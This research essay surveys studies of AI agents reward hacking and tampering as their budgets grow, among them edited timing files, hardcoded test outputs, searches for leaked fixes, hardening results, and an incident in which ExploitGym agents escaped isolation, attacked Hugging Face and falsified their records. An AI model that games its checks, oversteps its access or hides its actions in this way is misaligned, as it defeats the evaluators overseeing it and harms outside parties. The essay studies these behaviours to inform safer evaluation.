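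Thaman gives an example of tampering, reconstructed from patterns that recurred in the runs. An agent has to make a program run four times faster. It reads the file that times the program, cuts the number of timed rounds from ten to two, and adds 50 milliseconds to the original version's time. The file then reports a 5.1-fold speedup, nearly all of it due to these edits. The plan is short, and the agent learns everything it needs about the reward channel by reading one file.

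The two-player games provide a better comparison between looking and interfering. Roth and colleagues put two files in the same folder. One revealed the opponent's private instructions, and anything a model wrote in the other would appear in the opponent's view of the game. Across 12 models, the models read the first file in an average of 17.5% of attempts but wrote in the second in only 3.8%. Seven models never wrote in the second file, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of attempts.

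The two files were equally easy to reach, so the length of the search can't explain this gap. To write to the second file, a model has to understand what the file does and be willing to manipulate another player. Manipulating an opponent isn't quite reward tampering, because the opponent is part of the game rather than the scoring. But the gap suggests that how often models read leaked answers will overestimate how often they would interfere with their reward channel, even when interfering takes no more steps.

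### Hardening the environment

Developers can make exploits more expensive without changing the task, which researchers call *hardening*. Thaman tested four measures, separately and together.

| Measure | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names, or require a one-off code in each intermediate result | 5.2% |
| Verify every step | 4.4% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
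| Protect the grader's files and reject badly formed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

These measures act on different parts of an exploit. Removing the grader's index makes the two-call solution to the log task impossible. Verifying each step means a faked result must pass recalculation, and producing one that does may take as much work as doing the task. If each measure independently removed its own share of exploits, all four together would leave about 1.3%. The actual figure was lower, possibly because agents sometimes switched to another exploit when only one was blocked.

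Hardening barely changed the task success rate, which fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. This doesn't prove that every agent that had exploited a task could have solved it, because the grader already counted many fabricated results as failures, and preventing those wouldn't lower the success rate.

The 0.8% figure also covers only exploits that the rules could detect, and they may miss an agent that looks for a missing file. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, recorded such attempts in newer models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nine models each had three tries at 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects. The agents could read the code from before a fix and had to work out the fix. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code, so the agents could not find the existing fix.

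Nearly every model looked for one anyway. Some searched the project's history for later changes, then its raw storage for deleted ones, and then the rest of the disk for another copy of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, as its only recorded search was for installed software in a task about a build failure. Gui regards that search as ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' searches may also have been innocent, since programmers often have honest reasons to look through installed libraries.

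Hardening therefore prevented these exploits from succeeding, but models still used part of their budget trying them. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, recalled that a video-decoding fault had a published fix and tried to download it. When that failed, it retried the connection, searched the local history, and finally worked out a fix by analysing the code.

Gui reports that models usually started with honest work and began searching for the answer once that work stalled. Countdown-Code shows the same order, with models beginning to cheat as their honest progress levelled off. o3 was an exception in the log task, where it found the leaked index while still familiarizing itself with the task. Both orders are consistent with a guided search. An exploit that lies along the route to the honest solution takes almost no extra searching to find, so it can come first. One that needs a separate search comes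 up later, when the honest plans that the model thinks of first have failed.

Gui chose nearly all of the tasks to be hard, so they can't show how strongly difficulty drives models to search for the answer. The two tasks on which no model searched for it were correcting an email address and adding a file type to a description, where a model is unlikely to get stuck working honestly. Gui suspects that the models learned to search for leaked fixes in training environments that contained them. If so, much of the search for this exploit had already happened during training, and the models were repeating a strategy that no longer worked on Gui's tasks.

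## What changes as the budget grows

With a larger budget, an agent that resorts to an exploit when honest work stalls might have finished the task, or it might just as easily have used the extra compute to look for a better exploit. A developer can enlarge the budget by letting the same model take more steps, setting it to reason for longer, or switching to a more capable model, and these changes don't all have the same effect.

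### A possible sequence

Suppose the engineers change the scoring program so that a black image earns only 0.5. The sorting robot works through plans in order of length until its budget runs out, then carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. Three plans earn reward:

| Plan | Commands | Reward | Evaluations that guarantee finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drape the rag over the lens | 5 | 0.5 | 1,364 |
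| Sort the parts | 12 | 0.95 | 22 million |
| Fix a photograph of full trays in front of the lens | 18 | 1 | 92 billion |

With a budget of 300 evaluations, the robot finds nothing that earns reward. With 10,000, it finds a simple exploit and uses the rag. With 100 million, it does the task honestly by sorting the parts. With 100 billion, it turns to elaborate tampering and puts up the photograph.

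The sequence depends on the plans' rewards as well as their lengths. If a black image still earned 1, no larger budget would produce a better plan than using the rag. If the photograph earned less than 0.95, perhaps because somebody would soon take it down, the robot would keep sorting no matter how long it searched. If the score rose with each sorted part, a robot that followed partial rewards could find the sorting plan in under 100 evaluations, before it found the rag. Real agents may therefore skip stages or go through them in a different order.

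### Too little reasoning to produce anything

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ten tasks, each with four hours to improve a program that trains or modifies an AI model. The researchers then ran each agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agents couldn't reach. Most of the agents attempted the tasks at five or six levels of reasoning effort.

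Of 290 attempts, 19 could not be scored because the agent submitted no usable code or its code failed to produce a valid model. This happened in 12 of the 80 attempts at the two lowest effort levels (15%), but in only 2 of the 110 at the two highest (about 2%). This pattern fits the first stage of the sequence, in which the agent finds neither an exploit nor an honest solution.

More effort also led to more ambitious work. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns, rather than only adjusting things like the length of training, rose from 8% at the lowest effort level to 64% at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196, on a scale where the original program scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Individual agents didn't improve steadily, though, and Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort.

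We can't tell from these results whether more reasoning makes cheating less common. Chi and colleagues don't report how often the agents tried to cheat, and the agents had little opportunity to do so, since only their source code reached the final evaluation. An agent that can easily see an exploit might skip the first stage. For example, the models that had learned to copy leaked answers could earn their reward with almost no reasoning.

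### Passing the tests and doing the job

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents much larger jobs. The agents had to write 30 programs, each from a description. The programs ranged from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could run visible tests, which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in a single query.

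The *gap* is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. Most agents ended up passing nearly all the visible tests, so the gap mainly reflects how many hidden tests they failed. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had one.

The gap also grew with program size. It was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. This fits the finding that harder tasks bring more exploits, since a given budget covers less of a larger program.

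More search by the same model helped much less than a better model. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising it:

- *Linear* keeps revising one program and returns the last version.
- *Autoresearch* also revises one program, but keeps the version that has passed the most visible tests.
- *AIDE* grows a tree of versions and builds on the most promising one.

None of the three was reliably best. OpenAI's Codex agent had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest with AIDE. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was between 43 and 48 points with all three. More steps didn't reliably close the gap either. In typical runs with Codex and Claude Code, the gap grew towards the end, and the largest gaps often grew further.

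One run with AIDE reversed the middle of the sequence. Codex wrote a real 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search also produced a 2,900-line program that stored the right output for every visible test and looked it up. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it because of its higher visible score. If the search had stopped at the real compiler, it would have returned a much better program.

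### What the gap counts

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a join. An agent could write such a program in good faith and leave it unfinished.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a different set of tests, which contained only valid programs. The compiler can't have been written to exploit SpecBench's visible tests, since they played no part in its development, though Zhao and colleagues still call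 the result reward hacking. A 14.5-point gap can evidently arise simply because developers overlooked a type of test.

The gap also doesn't reliably show how behaviour changes during a search. It can't be larger than the share of visible tests passed, so a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. As the agent begins to pass visible tests, the gap can grow even if all its work is honest.

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, which suggests that the agent had been able to do the work but had no reason to. On the C compiler, adding them widened the gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled to satisfy the extra tests, which placed conflicting requirements on the same code.

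An earlier study, published with SpecBench, followed agents for 100 steps on two other benchmarks. In one of them, Kernel-Bench, agents write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved exceeded the share where the hidden score improved by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

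This result suggests that longer searches bring more exploits, but it has the same weakness as SpecBench. An honest improvement to one small program may make no difference to a full training run, and the study would then count it as reward hacking. The other benchmark, ALE-Bench, includes problems such as scheduling and packing. On it, 46.8% of runs improved the visible score without improving the hidden one, but the study doesn't break this figure down by step. The evidence that exploits increase with the number of steps therefore comes only from Kernel-Bench.

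In the same study, the model also spent some of its computation on self-criticism. Whenever the visible score improved, it reviewed its earlier steps for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. The rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on Kernel-Bench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Extra computation for checking doesn't reliably produce honest work either, at least while the visible score still determines which version is kept.

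### When more capable agents exploit more

Older work found the opposite relationship between capability and exploits. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings with nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks, and in some settings also the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the real task. In four of those cases, the change was abrupt.

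In one example, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. With a small network, the agent merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Once the network exceeded a certain size, the agent learned to stop the car on the slip road for good. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived. This is gaming, because the agent did not interfere with how speed was measured.

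Longer training could have a similar effect. In an Atari game where the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, true performance improved early in training and then declined. But a flawed reward didn't always hurt true performance. In another version of the game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also scored more points under the game's ordinary scoring.

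The two sets of results are compatible because an exploit could outscore the honest solution in only one of them. On the motorway, the best plan under the flawed reward was bad for the passengers, so an agent that got better at maximising reward was bound to get worse at the task. In SpecBench, a correct program also passes all the visible tests, so an exploit can at best tie with it. A weak model can reach the top visible score only with brittle code, but a strong one can also write a working program.

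A tie gives the strong model no extra reward for choosing the working program. It probably writes one because its earlier training made good code the first thing it tries. The equivalent in the robot example would be a guide that gives the sorting commands a high probability. The two experiments also cover different ranges of ability. Pan and colleagues' smallest networks couldn't find the exploit, whereas even the weakest models in SpecBench could satisfy the visible tests.

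Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found a pattern closer to SpecBench's in science problems. Weaker models were more likely to guess or use trial and error when they couldn't solve a problem properly. On a set of hard maths problems, an instruction to avoid such shortcuts, with permission to give no answer, cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though none of them interfered with the marking.

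Models of similar ability can exploit at different rates. Among the 12 models that Roth and colleagues compared on text games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had similar win rates without exploits (58.3% and 56.9%), but Claude used an exploit in 9.5% of attempts and GLM in 25.9%, averaged over four kinds of exploit.

### A long plan aimed at the scorer

The clearest case of elaborate tampering so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some agents had budgets large enough to work for several days. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone in.

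OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, concluded that the main motive was apparently to learn how the benchmark scored them, not to steal answers.

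Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general exploit that produced the required proof without doing the task and would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof, so they spent days looking for ways to change the task, the scoring or the records of their own actions. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

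This plan was very long compared with those in the earlier experiments. The agents had to get into another company's systems, find information there about the scorer, and use it to make a cheat look legitimate, and none of these steps earned reward along the way. Strictly speaking, the attack was preparation for tampering, because learning about a scorer doesn't change a score. Other agents in the group were working directly on altering the scoring and the records.

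The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer meant their plan took much more effort than necessary. Their error was the opposite of the one in the Doom experiment, where a flawed world model made a useless exploit look valuable. These agents thought a working exploit was worthless, and they had enough budget left to look for another. With only a few hours each, they might have submitted the easier version or given up.

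Working together also let the agents search much more widely, because a single message could share one agent's discovery with all the others. One agent that had little budget left gave its findings to another with far more, which went on to direct hundreds of agents. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

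The incident is limited evidence about budgets. Nobody ran the same agents with less time or without contact with each other, so we can't separate the effects of budget, number of agents and ability. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and other models might have stopped sooner. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and found that these readers made mistakes. In the period METR examined, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined, though many of its agents stopped abruptly for reasons METR couldn't determine.

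### Does honest success come before elaborate tampering?

In the robot example, the planner sorts the parts successfully and later finds something that gives more reward. The agents in the July incident instead turned to elaborate tampering because everything easier had failed or seemed to have failed. The ones that went looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, so they couldn't succeed honestly, and they had ruled out the easy exploit by mistake.

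The coding agents Gui tested also tended to look for the answer once honest work stalled, and some kept searching even after recognising that they were in a test environment.

An experiment on a model's internal activity suggests that failure causes some of this cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. Weakening it cut the share of runs in which the agent cheated from 97% to 39%, while weakening a pattern linked to desperation cut it only to 64%. In one example, the agent faced two tests that couldn't both pass, and with the first pattern weakened it still noticed the conflict. The change therefore seems to have affected how the agent responded to failure more than its ability to see the problem.

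A single agent can therefore be at different stages on different tasks. With the same budget, it may solve an easy task honestly, use a crude exploit on a harder one, and begin an elaborate exploit on an impossible one. The budget's size relative to the task's difficulty probably matters more than its absolute size.

### Early and crude, or late and capable?

People disagree about when tampering should first appear. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum question from a self-described uninformed reader, argues that it should appear early. If reward is a number, the quickest way to raise it is to change the number. Each advanced AI system should therefore find this trick, lose interest in everything else and stop responding to commands. Tampering would be obvious, and mostly a nuisance to the developers.

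The argument that tampering appears late is that it requires knowledge weak agents lack. On this view, weak agents look safe because they can't think of tampering, and the first agents that can may also be able to do it well.

Simple agents do tamper early when the means are easy to reach. GenProg deleted the files that held the correct answers, and Metoyer's agents reset their needs almost from the start of training. But the forum argument is wrong that an agent will consider changing the number just because that would be quick. In one Wordle experiment by Roth and colleagues, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the solution file when the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it themselves. Tampering also doesn't have to disable the agent. An agent that expects people to check its work has to keep acting, as the ExploitGym agents did for days.

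Elaborate tampering, however, has so far needed capable agents, and the July incident is the main example. Each view is therefore mostly right about a different kind of tampering. The remaining disagreement is about whether crude tampering gives developers useful warning of elaborate tampering.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. As models improve, they solve more tasks honestly and have less use for crude exploits, so developers may see cheating decline and conclude that they have fixed it. The abrupt changes Pan and colleagues found are another reason for doubt, since the behaviour of the small networks on the motorway did not indicate what larger ones would do. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators of the July incident, calls the incident a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last.

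That is a personal opinion, but evidence of concealment gives it some support. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the agent records that METR examined. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR points out that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in the records. However, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and attacked an outside company, so their plan was elaborate but not subtle. They also seemed to be trying to fool an automatic scorer, and only rarely people.

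Developers who want an early warning of reward tampering would probably learn little from testing a capable model on tasks it can solve, because it is likely to find an honest solution before an exploit. Short tests of impossible tasks might reveal only crude exploits. The July agents showed what they would do when they had impossible tasks, several days to work on them, and a reason to think the simple exploit would fail.
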